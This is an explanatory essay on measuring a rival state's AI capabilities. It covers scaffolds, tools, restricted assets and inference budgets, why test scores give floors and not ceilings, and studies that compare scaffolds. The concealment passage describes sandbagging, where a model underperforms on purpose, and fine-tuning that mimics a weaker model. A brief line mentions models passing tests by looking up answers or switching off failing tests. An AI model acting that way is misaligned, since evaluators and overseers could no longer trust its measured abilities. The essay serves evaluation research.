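# Scaffolding, tools and inference budgets in judging a rival state's AI capabilities

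## What a capability test measures: the model, the system around it and the budget

A capability test gives an AI system a set of tasks and records how many it completes. Companies run such tests before they release a product, and governments have begun to run them on models built abroad to help judge threats and check rivals' promises. The scores are easy to misread because a test runs one model inside one piece of software, with certain tools and a set amount of computing power. The rival may run the same model inside better software, give it data that nobody else holds and use many times as much computing power on each task. How much better could the system perform under those conditions than it did in the test, and can an outsider put an upper limit on the difference?

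### Weights, tokens and access

These systems are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe such a model as a network of simple processing units, and its weights as the strengths of the connections between them. Training adjusts the weights over very many examples until the model produces the outputs the developer wants. After that, the weights are a fixed file of numbers, and anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

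Running a trained model is called inference. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces new tokens one after another. Each token takes computing power, so evaluators usually count the inference budget (the computing power they allow for one task) in tokens. Many current models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they have room for more of it. Improving a system's results by using more computing power at inference is called inference-time scaling.

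A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let outsiders use the model through an API, an interface through which a customer's program sends text and gets text back. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights up for download. Some models are not available to outsiders in either way. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than the ones the public can use. A state with a secret programme could hold back a good deal more.

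A model is also different from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, filters and web access. Below, "bare model" means the trained weights run with a plain prompt or a minimal, generic wrapper. "Full internal system" means all the models, software, tools, data, experts and computing power that a rival state can bring together.

### One agent, one task

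A scaffold, or harness, is the software that runs a model in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the scaffold inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks such an agent to fix a program that crashes on some inputs.

The scaffold first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, a note about the folder and the permissions, and the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running the program on a sample file. The model cannot run anything itself, so the scaffold executes the command, adds the result (here an error report) to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back for another round of inference. The next output may be a change to the code, and the one after that a request to run the program's tests. If the tests fail, the scaffold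 adds the failure report to the prompt and repeats the process.

The model's weights stay the same throughout. The agent's earlier attempts are recorded only as text in the prompt or files on the machine, and the prompt has a maximum length, called the context window. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, enough to fill the context window, so Codex replaces the text in the prompt with a shorter version once it passes a set length. The loop ends when the model produces a message with no tool call, and the edited code is the submission.

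The scaffold's builder decides much of this, including which tools to offer, how much of an error report to pass on, what the summary keeps, and how many failures to allow before giving up. A bad summary can leave out a fact the model needs. The builder can also add retrieval, which fetches documents into the prompt while the model works, or run several copies of the model that divide the job and check one another's work.

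The program's tests serve as an answer checker, meaning a test, program or person that tells correct outputs from wrong ones. If a model repairs the program in one attempt out of twenty, and the attempts are independent, the probability that a hundred attempts include at least one good repair is above 99 percent. The answer checker will find that repair. Without it, the user would have no way to choose among the hundred candidates.

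### Capability as a function

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it). Bengio and colleagues include the words "in specific conditions" in their own definition, and those conditions are most of the difficulty in judging a rival's AI.

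One can write them out. Let C(M, S, T, A, B) be the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes, where

- M is the model, that is, a particular set of weights;
- S is the scaffold;
- T is the set of tools, including retrieval from public sources;
- A is the set of restricted assets: data, expertise or hardware that only a government or a few bodies hold;
- B is the inference budget.

The last four letters follow a division proposed in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The paper distinguishes inference gain (from B), systems gain (from S and T) and asset gain (from A). It also counts fine-tuning for a narrow purpose, which is further training on specialised examples, as a systems gain. But in the notation here, such fine-tuning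 produces new weights and therefore a new M.

A test measures C at one point, which the evaluator chooses to suit the test's purpose. The research group Epoch AI recommends using a standard scaffold to compare models, and leading commercial products to measure how far the frontier has moved. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union, makes a similar distinction in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Comparing models may require holding prompts and settings constant, while finding out what a model can do requires elicitation, which means adjusting them to get the model's best performance. Many published scores come from tests that were not designed to find a model's maximum capability.

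A rival government needs the maximum. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that countries may want to evaluate each other's models to make sure that progress is slow, or to establish some particular property of a model. A defence ministry with no treaty in view might want the same information in order to prepare for cyberattacks. In both cases the quantity of interest is

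C_max = the highest value of C(M, S, T, A, B) over all combinations within the rival's reach.

The table below gives invented results for a single model on 100 tasks of finding flaws in software.

| Who runs it | Scaffold | Tools | Restricted assets | Tokens per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | minimal loop | code interpreter | none | 1 million | 22 |
| Evaluator, larger budget | minimal loop | code interpreter | none | 20 million | 35 |
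| Rival | its own | code interpreter, debugger | none | 1 million | 41 |
| Rival, larger budget | its own | code interpreter, debugger | none | 20 million | 63 |
| Rival, full internal system | its own | code interpreter, debugger | archive of unpublished flaws | 20 million | 71 |

### Why the score is a floor

If the evaluator has run only the test in the first row, the score of 22 is a floor on what the rival can do, because the rival could run the same test and get the same result, give or take chance. This holds only if the rival can reproduce the set-up. If the evaluator's scaffold were better than anything the rival could build, the score would show what the weights allow, not what the rival can do today. The model must also have actually solved the tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns of models that pass by finding the answers online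 or by switching off the test that fails. Finally, the floor applies only to the tasks in the test, since results under controlled conditions may overstate or understate performance in real operations.

A ceiling is the opposite claim, that the system can do no more than this under stated conditions. A reader could not predict the 71 in the last row from the first row. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds but not upper ones, because no principled method exists for telling whether the elicitation was as good as it could be. A system that fails a test may pass it with a new scaffold or further training. By October 2026, *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) described it as a commonplace that tests set only a lower bound on capability.

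Running more trials does not fix this, but it does strengthen the evidence about the setup tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines an "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result from a given number of trials can shift the odds between two hypotheses about risk. For example, one hypothesis might be that the system succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of trials, and the other that it never succeeds. If 300 independent trials all fail, the odds in favour of the dangerous hypothesis shrink by a factor of 0.99^300, or to about one twentieth of what they were, and no outcome of 300 trials could shrink them further. That is respectable evidence, but only about the success rate with this scaffold, these tools and this budget. Even 300,000 failures with the setup in the first row of the table would not show how often the system succeeds with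 a different one.

### What would turn it into a ceiling

The missing premise is a limit on the gain from everything the evaluator did not try. If g is the most that any combination within the rival's reach can add to the measured score, then

C_max ≤ C(measured) + g.

In the table, the true gain, g, is 49 tasks. An evaluator who knew that g was at most 50 could correctly infer a ceiling of 72 from the score of 22, but that knowledge would have to come from outside the test. Estimating g by adding up the gains from separate changes is also risky, because changes can add more in combination than they do separately. In the table, the larger budget alone adds 13 tasks and the rival's scaffold and debugger alone add 19, for a sum of 32, but all three together add 41. These numbers are invented, though Goemans and colleagues observe that many real advances come from such combinations.

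An evaluator's own result would also be a ceiling, up to statistical error, if the evaluator had the rival's best model, a scaffold and tools at least as good, the same restricted assets and at least as large a budget, and if better equipment never lowered the score. Barnett and Thiergart set a similar condition for misuse tests, that the evaluators must be better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. They think this is likely when the attacker is an amateur but doubtful when it is a state, which has specialised experts and a classified level of ability. That doubt usually applies when one state tests another's model.

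Some authors nonetheless use "capability evaluation" to mean a procedure that does yield an upper bound. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines it as a procedure that establishes a limit on how high particular models will score on a risk measure in a particular deployment setting. This conflicts with Barnett and Thiergart less than it seems to, because a developer testing its own product can know the setting in which it will run, so most of the letters in C are fixed. A foreign evaluator would have to learn them first. It could learn something about B through compute accounting, in which a state declares what its AI chips did and inspectors check the declaration, limiting how much computing is unaccounted for.

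In practice, evaluators have long treated low scores as ceilings on capability, with some justification, because a model that fails at nearly every easy version of a task is unlikely to manage the hard version with any scaffold. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes how developers and researchers built ever harder tests so that they could keep making this argument, and how by early 2026 the leading models were reaching top scores on those too. Goemans and colleagues accept that the base model may still limit what a scaffold or a larger budget can achieve, but they call the absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". They propose that evaluators ask what an actor with given resources can elicit over a given time, which is more tractable if the actor's resources are known.

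### What the evaluator can change

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into levels. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box access gives full access to the internals and allows fine-tuning.

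An ordinary API gives black-box access, which lets the evaluator write any scaffold, connect any tools, supply its own secret data and make repeated attempts. The evaluator can often set the reasoning effort too, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists among the settings that an API for outside evaluators should preferably offer. But the API operator's safeguards can hide what the model could otherwise do, and its limits on the number of requests can leave too few results for sound statistics. According to Bolin, the server in OpenAI's API also decides how to arrange the prompt and controls the system message, the part with the highest priority.

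An evaluator that has the model's weights can train away refusals, fine-tune on specialist material, study the internals and use as many tokens as its chips allow. It also becomes responsible for running the model properly. Compressed weights, bugs in the inference software or a wrongly formatted prompt can degrade a model without any visible error. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to compare a first batch of results with scores published by the developer or others, but there are no published scores for a rival's secret model.

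Commercial hosts make these mistakes too. When Epoch AI ran an open-weight OpenAI model through several of them, one host failed to pass the reasoning-effort setting to the model, and the scores were the same at all three levels. An evaluator who saw only that host's results might have concluded that extra inference doesn't improve this model's scores.

Even white-box access covers only the model (M), because the model file doesn't include the rival's scaffold, tools, assets or budget. *Frontier AI Auditing* has a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for material such as source code, training data and internal test results. It describes this access as highly limited at present, even for evaluators who work with a developer's consent.

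### Three ways to fall short

When a test misses something, the remedy depends on the cause. Scher and Thiergart mention several causes, which all involve resources, know-how or concealment.

An evaluator short of resources knows what to do but has too few chips, too few specialists or too little time to do it. Even with the cooperation of the American company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation group Apollo Research had less than a week to test its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues.

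A lack of know-how is harder for an evaluator to notice. A better scaffold may not exist yet, or the rival's engineers may have built one and kept it secret. The evaluator can spend its whole budget, see the scores level off and reasonably believe it has found the model's limit.

Concealment means hiding some of a model's capability from the evaluator. The developer may hand over a weakened version of the model, or the model may perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites van der Weij and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can make a model imitate the capability profile of a weaker one. Defences against concealment, such as proof that the tested weights are the ones in use, have little to do with scaffolds and budgets.

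Resources and know-how are the main concern here because they remain a problem even when the rival is honest. If a state handed over its real weights and answered every question truthfully, the evaluator would still lack the state's chips and classified data, and neither side would know what scaffold the state's engineers might write a year later.

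## What theory says about bounding a system from its weights

An evaluator that holds a rival's weights can, in principle, work out how the model responds to any input. But it can't prove from the weights that no scaffold will take the system past some level, unless there is a limit on the rest of the system. Theory does give some narrower bounds, and it shows what an evaluator would need to know about the rival to use them.

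### Fixed weights that can run any program

A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer. Its controller has a fixed number of states and follows a fixed table of rules to read and write symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can reproduce the behaviour of any other Turing machine whose description is on the tape. Under the Church–Turing thesis, a universal machine can compute anything any computer can, given enough time and tape.

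A language model on its own falls short of this. It reads inputs of limited length, so without randomness in its outputs it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that adding an external memory can make a model computationally universal. The construction uses Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, with its weights unchanged, inside a simple scaffold. The memory is a list of named entries that hold the symbols on the tape, the current position and the next prompt. In each cycle the scaffold takes that prompt, fills in the symbol at the current position and sends the text to the model. It then searches the reply for instructions such as "write 0, move right, use prompt B next", carries them out in the memory and repeats the cycle until the entry for the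 next prompt reads "halt".

The prompts encode a known universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. In state A, for example, the machine leaves the symbol alone and moves right, then switches to state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in A if it was 1. One of the 15 states ignores the symbol, so the model can receive only 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29 and got the right output each time, which completes the proof that this model, with this loop and enough memory, can run any program.

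C_max has no ceiling on any computable task if the scaffold and the budget are unlimited. This rules out the argument that if a network cannot do a certain kind of reasoning, no system built on it can.

Schuurmans had restricted the scaffold's text processing to operations that a finite automaton can perform, so the software outside the model was not a universal computer by itself. This restriction addresses the obvious objection that the scaffold, rather than the model, does the computing. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, still regard this outside processing as a weakness and remove it. In their version, Gemini 1.5 Pro reads two symbols at a time from the front of a long string and adds one or two symbols to the end. With a single prompt, the model correctly applies all 2,027 rules of a universal system, and the remaining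 software only moves the reading window and appends the output.

A harder version of the objection is that somebody has to write a flaw-finding program and put it on the tape before either system can find flaws in software. Anyone who has such a program can run it much faster on an ordinary computer. At ten model calls a second, a computation of a billion steps would take about three years.

Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, supply the best evidence for this objection. They repeat the proof for a Llama 4 model, and then for untrained networks with random weights. Above a minimum size, the untrained networks also apply every rule correctly, once a small trained network translates the symbols into inputs that work. They draw a different conclusion from this, that training adds "programmability", or how easily a user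 can find a prompt that produces the desired behaviour, and that failures to elicit a behaviour are in principle failures of prompting. But if a random network passes the same test as a frontier model, passing it is no evidence of danger. Universality removes the unconditional ceiling, but gives no reason to expect a rival to get near what it permits. How near a rival could get depends on how much a scaffold can add when its builder does not already know how to do the task.

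### Many attempts and an answer checker

The simplest such scaffold tries again. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each independent attempt has a 0.001 probability of success, a thousand attempts will produce at least one success about 63 percent of the time, and five thousand will do so about 99 percent of the time. An evaluator that made only a hundred attempts would see no success about 90 percent of the time.

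If n attempts at a task all fail, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that p, the chance of success on a single attempt, is below roughly 3/n. A rival that makes N attempts with the same set-up then has a chance of at most about 3N/n of succeeding at least once. To push that below 1 percent, the evaluator needs 300 times as many attempts as the rival will make, on every task that matters. An evaluator with less computing power than the rival cannot establish such a ceiling just by running more attempts.

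In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. On a set of competitive programming problems, coverage for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, rose from 0.02 percent to 7.1 percent. On real software repairs, where each attempt was a full run with a scaffold, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9 percent with one attempt to 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, solved 43 percent.

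Repeated attempts do not help every model. None of the eight Pythia models solved any of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts, which Brown and colleagues attribute to a lack of code in their training data. They also note that a model that gives every token sequence some probability would reach full coverage with unlimited attempts. That argument has the same weakness as universality, because the number of attempts needed may be larger than any computer could make.

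Coverage usually rises slowly as the number of attempts grows over several orders of magnitude, while the formula for a single task gives a curve that rises quickly and then flattens. The difference arises because a benchmark may mix problems with p = 0.1 and problems with p = 0.0001, so more attempts keep solving hard problems long after the easy ones are solved. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) credits Schaeffer and colleagues with the explanation that success rates per problem have a heavy tail, meaning that an appreciable share of problems have very small but non-zero success rates. An evaluator with a small budget cannot tell those problems from impossible ones.

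So far the calculation assumes that somebody can recognise a right answer. Let the answer checker accept every right answer and also 1 percent of wrong ones. With p = 0.001, the share of accepted answers that are right is

0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 9 percent.

The number of attempts does not appear in this expression, so a larger budget won't raise the share of accepted answers that are correct. A system that stops at the first accepted answer will stop after about 91 attempts on average, usually with a wrong answer. Better checking will raise the share. Adding a second checker with the same error rate, but independent mistakes, would raise it to about 91 percent.

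Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this limit in real programming tasks. They let models retry until their code passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, then ran the accepted code through a much larger set of hidden tests. More of the weaker models' accepted programs were wrong. For some of these models, accepted programs were right less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no budget would let them catch up by retrying against those tests. When Stroebl and colleagues penalized wrong programs, the best number of attempts was often below ten, and sometimes zero. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reproduces the link between weak models and false acceptances on three sets of programming problems.

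This ceiling holds at any budget, but it depends on both the model and the checker, and the rival may have a better checker than the evaluator. For formal mathematical proofs, a program can check every step without false acceptances. For mathematical word problems, Brown and colleagues could select answers only by voting among them or by having a second model score them. Going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised a small Llama model's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the attempts, from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. The share for which these methods picked a correct answer rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent.

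### What extra inference is worth in training

An evaluator may know roughly how capability grows with the computing power used in training. If the evaluator also knew how much training compute extra inference was equivalent to, they could treat a rival's larger inference budget as a larger model and estimate g, the gain that the test missed.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, draws on a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI to compare inference with pre-training, the initial training that uses most of the data. Ten times as much inference on a task improves performance about as much as three to ten times as much pre-training compute, though the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. If the rate held over two tenfold increases, a hundredfold inference budget would be worth 9 to 100 times the pre-training compute. Ord also cites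 Epoch AI's estimate that pre-training compute for language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that pace, a rival with a hundred times the test's inference budget would be 1.4 to 2.9 years ahead of what the test showed.

The range is wide, and the analysis behind it is older than the models that developers train specifically to reason at length. The rate also differs from task to task. When Brown and colleagues gave two Llama models the same total inference compute, the 8-billion-parameter model covered more problems than the 70-billion-parameter one on three mathematical benchmarks. On competitive programming the larger model almost always did better. (Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights.)

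Simplified mathematical models suggest when extra inference stops being a good substitute for training. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a system that draws several candidate answers and picks one by a score. Extra inference beats extra training when the scoring is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. In *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026), further training also makes each later attempt more productive, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute does best to keep training until that effect fades. These models are too simple to supply numbers for a real system, but they are consistent with the Pythia result that an AI model needs some ability at a task before inference can substitute for training.

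An evaluator can use the levelling-off as a ceiling only with care, because it depends on the method. Performance with voting levels off after about a hundred attempts, while coverage with an automatic checker kept rising as the number of attempts grew by four orders of magnitude. A state can also spend far more on some tasks than on others. Ord points out that once performance depends on inference, an actor who wants high performance on just a few tasks can reach it with a wider range of models. A ministry with ten tasks may accept a price per task that would ruin a commercial service.

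### How errors add up, and how a system recovers

Many of the tasks that worry governments, such as breaking into a large network, take hundreds or thousands of steps. If every step must be right, and each is independently right with probability p, then a task of N steps succeeds with probability p^N. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual example, in which a system is 99 percent accurate per step and its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps.

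This looks like a promising source of ceilings, because an evaluator could measure accuracy on short tasks and calculate where long ones become hopeless. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round. The length at which success falls to a share s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

At 99 percent accuracy per step and s = 0.5, H is 69 steps. At 99.9 percent it is 693, and at 99.99 percent it is 6,931. These three systems would get nearly the same score on a short test. So a scaffold that removes nine errors in ten would hardly change the evaluator's scores, but it would let the system complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

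The assumption of a constant error rate is doubtful. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total, one word per turn. The first step was nearly always right, but within 15 turns even the best model tested on this task, Qwen3-32B, had the correct total less than half the time. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, later answers got worse. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. In a version with many additions in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps without written reasoning, while its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed over 100.

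Results on more realistic tasks have led to an argument about how to extrapolate to longer ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by the research organisation METR, measures a task's length by how long a human takes to complete it, and defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute a human would need. Doubling a task's length would then square the success rate, so an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25 percent chance of completing a two-day task.

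In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the proposal. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve, in which the exponent k sets whether the failure rate rises or falls during a task:

success = 0.5^((t/h)^k), where t is the task's length and h the time horizon.

A constant failure rate means k = 1, and Hamilton found values around 0.6. For a task ten times as long as the horizon, k = 1 gives a success rate of 0.1 percent and k = 0.6 gives about 6 percent. A government that treated the lower figure as a ceiling would have underestimated the success rate by a factor of more than 60.

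Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, challenges that revision too, proving that such curves cannot show a failure rate falling within a task. If some tasks are easier than others of the same length, the easy ones dominate the average at great lengths, and the curve flattens even if the failure rate is constant in every task. Repeated runs of the same task help separate these two explanations by showing how much of the variation comes from the task and how much from luck. In METR's data, Zhao finds no evidence of a falling rate for any model. For five leading models in the older of two data releases, the repeated runs point to a rising rate, but only under assumptions that the data cannot confirm. In the newer release, nine of ten leading models show the same pattern across all tasks, but none does when Zhao keeps only the tasks with measured human times. So nobody has a dependable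 rule for extending results from short tasks to long ones. Each of these curves also describes a model with one particular scaffold.

A different scaffold can let the same system complete longer tasks by repairing errors. Suppose a system makes a mistake in 1 percent of steps but catches and fixes nine mistakes in ten before they do harm. Its effective error rate is then 0.1 percent, and the task length it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* finds in its own model that survival over long runs depends mainly on the recovery rate. It also cites a study of 2,518 agent runs in which agents rarely caught their own errors. A scaffold can catch some errors for them, for instance by running tests after every change.

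In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. Leading models working alone usually failed beyond five or six disks.

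Their scaffold makes separate calls for every move and gives each call only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. It throws away replies that are too long or badly formatted, and takes votes on the rest until one answer leads by k votes. If a single reply is right with probability p and competes with one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

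At an error rate of one in a thousand, about what they measured for short replies, the chance of a million correct moves in a row without voting is around 10^−456. Accepting each move only once it leads by two votes raises that chance to 35 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 99.9 percent. The lead required grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reliability over very long tasks takes surprisingly little extra computation.

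The method needs conditions that many tasks do not meet. At every step, the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one, and the errors of separate calls must be largely independent. People must also have divided the task into steps beforehand. Meyerson and colleagues wrote the winning strategy into every prompt, and they acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle. The objection to the universality proofs therefore applies here too, though less strongly, because the scaffold's builders supplied the plan and the model only carried it out. Even so, an evaluator who had tested the bare model and set a ceiling at six disks would have been wrong about what the same weights could do with a scaffold.

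### When a bound does follow

Some upper limits still hold. If a rival can make at most N fresh attempts at a task, and each succeeds with probability at most p, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most N × p. With p at one in a million and N at 10,000, that is 1 percent. A limit on the state's total computing power would help to set N. It is harder to establish p, since confirming by direct trial that it is no higher than one in a million takes about three million attempts, all of them failures.

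The evaluator also has to assume a fixed set of tools. If the rival connects the model to an archive that contains the solution, p may go from nearly zero to nearly one. The same applies to the scaffold, which can contain a complete plan. An evaluator can reasonably assume that a rival's engineers have no plan for a problem that nobody has solved. That assumption is much weaker for breaking into computer networks, because experienced people can write down most of the steps.

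With an unlimited budget, a bound remains only where answers are hard to check. If a checker accepts every right answer and a share f of wrong ones, the proportion of accepted answers that are right is

p / (p + (1 − p) × f),

however many attempts the system makes. For an attack on widely used software, f is close to zero, because the attacker can try it on a copy. For a forecast of what a foreign government will do, f may be high for everyone until events decide the matter. Between these lie tasks such as weapons design, where f depends on the test facilities a state has. An evaluator cannot learn about those from the weights.

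## Experiments that change only the scaffold

Theory does not establish how much a scaffold affects performance, so researchers have measured this by running the same weights on the same tasks in different scaffolds. Their results for a single model range from no detectable difference to 48 percentage points. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons, so an evaluator using any of these numbers needs to know which comparison resembles their own test.

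### The first measurements

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that improve scores on different benchmarks. They needed a common unit and chose training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a technique is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement without the technique. If a model trained with compute C scores p, and the technique raises its score to p*, one estimates the compute C′ at which a model of the same family would score p* unaided. Then

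compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

One of their cases is Language Agent Tree Search (LATS), a scaffold in which the model writes code, tests it and explores several lines of revision as branches of a tree. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, than GPT-4 did with only a few solved examples in its prompt. Davidson and colleagues estimate that OpenAI used ten times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5. On that estimate, getting the same improvement from training would have taken more than ten times the compute, so the gain is above 10.

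LATS also used about 80 times as much inference. Ord cites a conversion rate at which 80 times the inference is equivalent to roughly 8 to 80 times the pre-training compute. The gain of 10 could therefore come entirely from the larger budget rather than from the tree search.

The survey also covers prompting, fine-tuning and tool use, and most of the techniques in it had gains above 5. Davidson and colleagues took all their data from other people's papers, and some of their estimates use very little data. They estimate a gain of about 400 for LATS on a question-answering benchmark from a line through two data points, and they call this estimate very uncertain. The unit also doesn't work for tasks the bare model cannot do at all, such as running a chemistry robot.

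In March 2024, METR tested versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on 195 tasks that ranged from fixing servers to answering research questions. OpenAI's post-training, the stage after pre-training in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools, raised GPT-4's success rate in a basic scaffold from 5 to 30 percent. METR then improved the scaffold by rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing and editing files. It also had the model propose eight actions at each step, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. Together, these changes raised the success rate from 30 to 38 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

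METR tentatively concluded that large gains are hard to get once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. It still expected substantial room for improvement, since it had limited access to the model and left many obvious techniques untried. The bigger number also matters to a foreign evaluator, because a state that obtained a rival's weights from before post-training would measure only the 5 percent unless it did that training itself.

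### Experiments that found large gaps

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, registered his predictions and then tested five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks that need web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Each model was to try every question three times in each of three scaffolds. ReAct, the simplest, alternates between reasoning and action. The second divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that reviews progress. The third has the model write a complete plan before it acts. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56 percent correctly with ReAct and 84 percent with the planner, actor and rater.

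That 28-point gap excludes runs cut short by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's API. Counting those runs as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had an interactive web browser and no text editor, while the other two had a search tool and an editor. Those two scaffolds helped Opus about equally in Starace's statistical model, so the tools may explain part of the apparent benefit of planning. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst scaffolds were never more than 6 points apart.

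Much of the other evidence for large gaps comes from one data set. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for a total of 21,730 runs costing about $40,000. On two of the benchmarks they compared a generalist scaffold with one written for the benchmark. The specialised scaffold won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where the agent has to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code, and 11 of 12 on a small set of software repairs. The generalist scaffold was usually cheaper. Kapoor and colleagues also report a ninefold difference in cost between two web-browsing scaffolds with nearly equal accuracy, but the two ran different models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

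*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collected 64 pairs of public results, mostly from this leaderboard, each pair showing the same model on the same benchmark in two scaffolds. The median gap was 15.6 points. In the most extreme pair, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 6 percent of the software repairs with the generalist scaffold and 54 percent with SWE-agent, which Princeton researchers designed for such work.

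Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used the leaderboard's data to study price as well as accuracy. In the best cases, a specialised scaffold matched the generalist scaffold's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so a hundredfold saving would equal two years of progress. After they controlled for price and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. But the hundredfold figure comes from curves that join the best results under each scaffold, so it may compare different models. They also warn that all their results depend on the generalist scaffold they use as a baseline.

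Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) also found large differences between scaffolds. In *MedicalHarness*, they ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. The scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for about a quarter of the variation in average scores. When the task was to find a fact in a long patient history, Google's Gemma 4 answered 49 percent of questions correctly in one scaffold and 77 percent in Codex. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often they produced an answer than in how good the answers were.

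### Experiments that found small gaps

In February 2026 METR responded to critics who suspected that its simple scaffolds were holding models back. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into their programming agents, Claude Code and Codex, and each has tuned its agent to its own models. METR compared the time horizons of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe. Triframe is METR's own scaffold, in which copies of the model propose and rate actions before each step.

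Neither Claude Code nor Codex outperformed the scaffold it was compared with. When METR resampled its results to see how much they depended on chance, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5 percent. Giving Claude Code 32 million tokens per task instead of 8 million barely changed its result. METR suggests one reason is that people mostly use these products interactively, with someone checking the work, while in its tests the agent works alone.

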